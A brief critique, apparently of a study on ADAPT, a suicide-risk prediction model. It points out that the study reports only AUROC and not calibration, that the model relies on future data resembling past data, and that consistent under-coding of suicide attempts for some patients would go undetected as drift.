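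The study reports only the AUROC, which doesn't show whether the predicted risks stayed accurate (calibration). Changes in recording often harm calibration first. ADAPT also relies on future data resembling some mixture of past data, and the researchers acknowledge that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would need other measures.

ADAPT predicts whether a suicide attempt will be coded in the record. If doctors at both health systems fail to code attempts by the same kinds of patients year after year, the missing codes won't show up as drift in the data, and ADAPT would keep underestimating those patients' risk.
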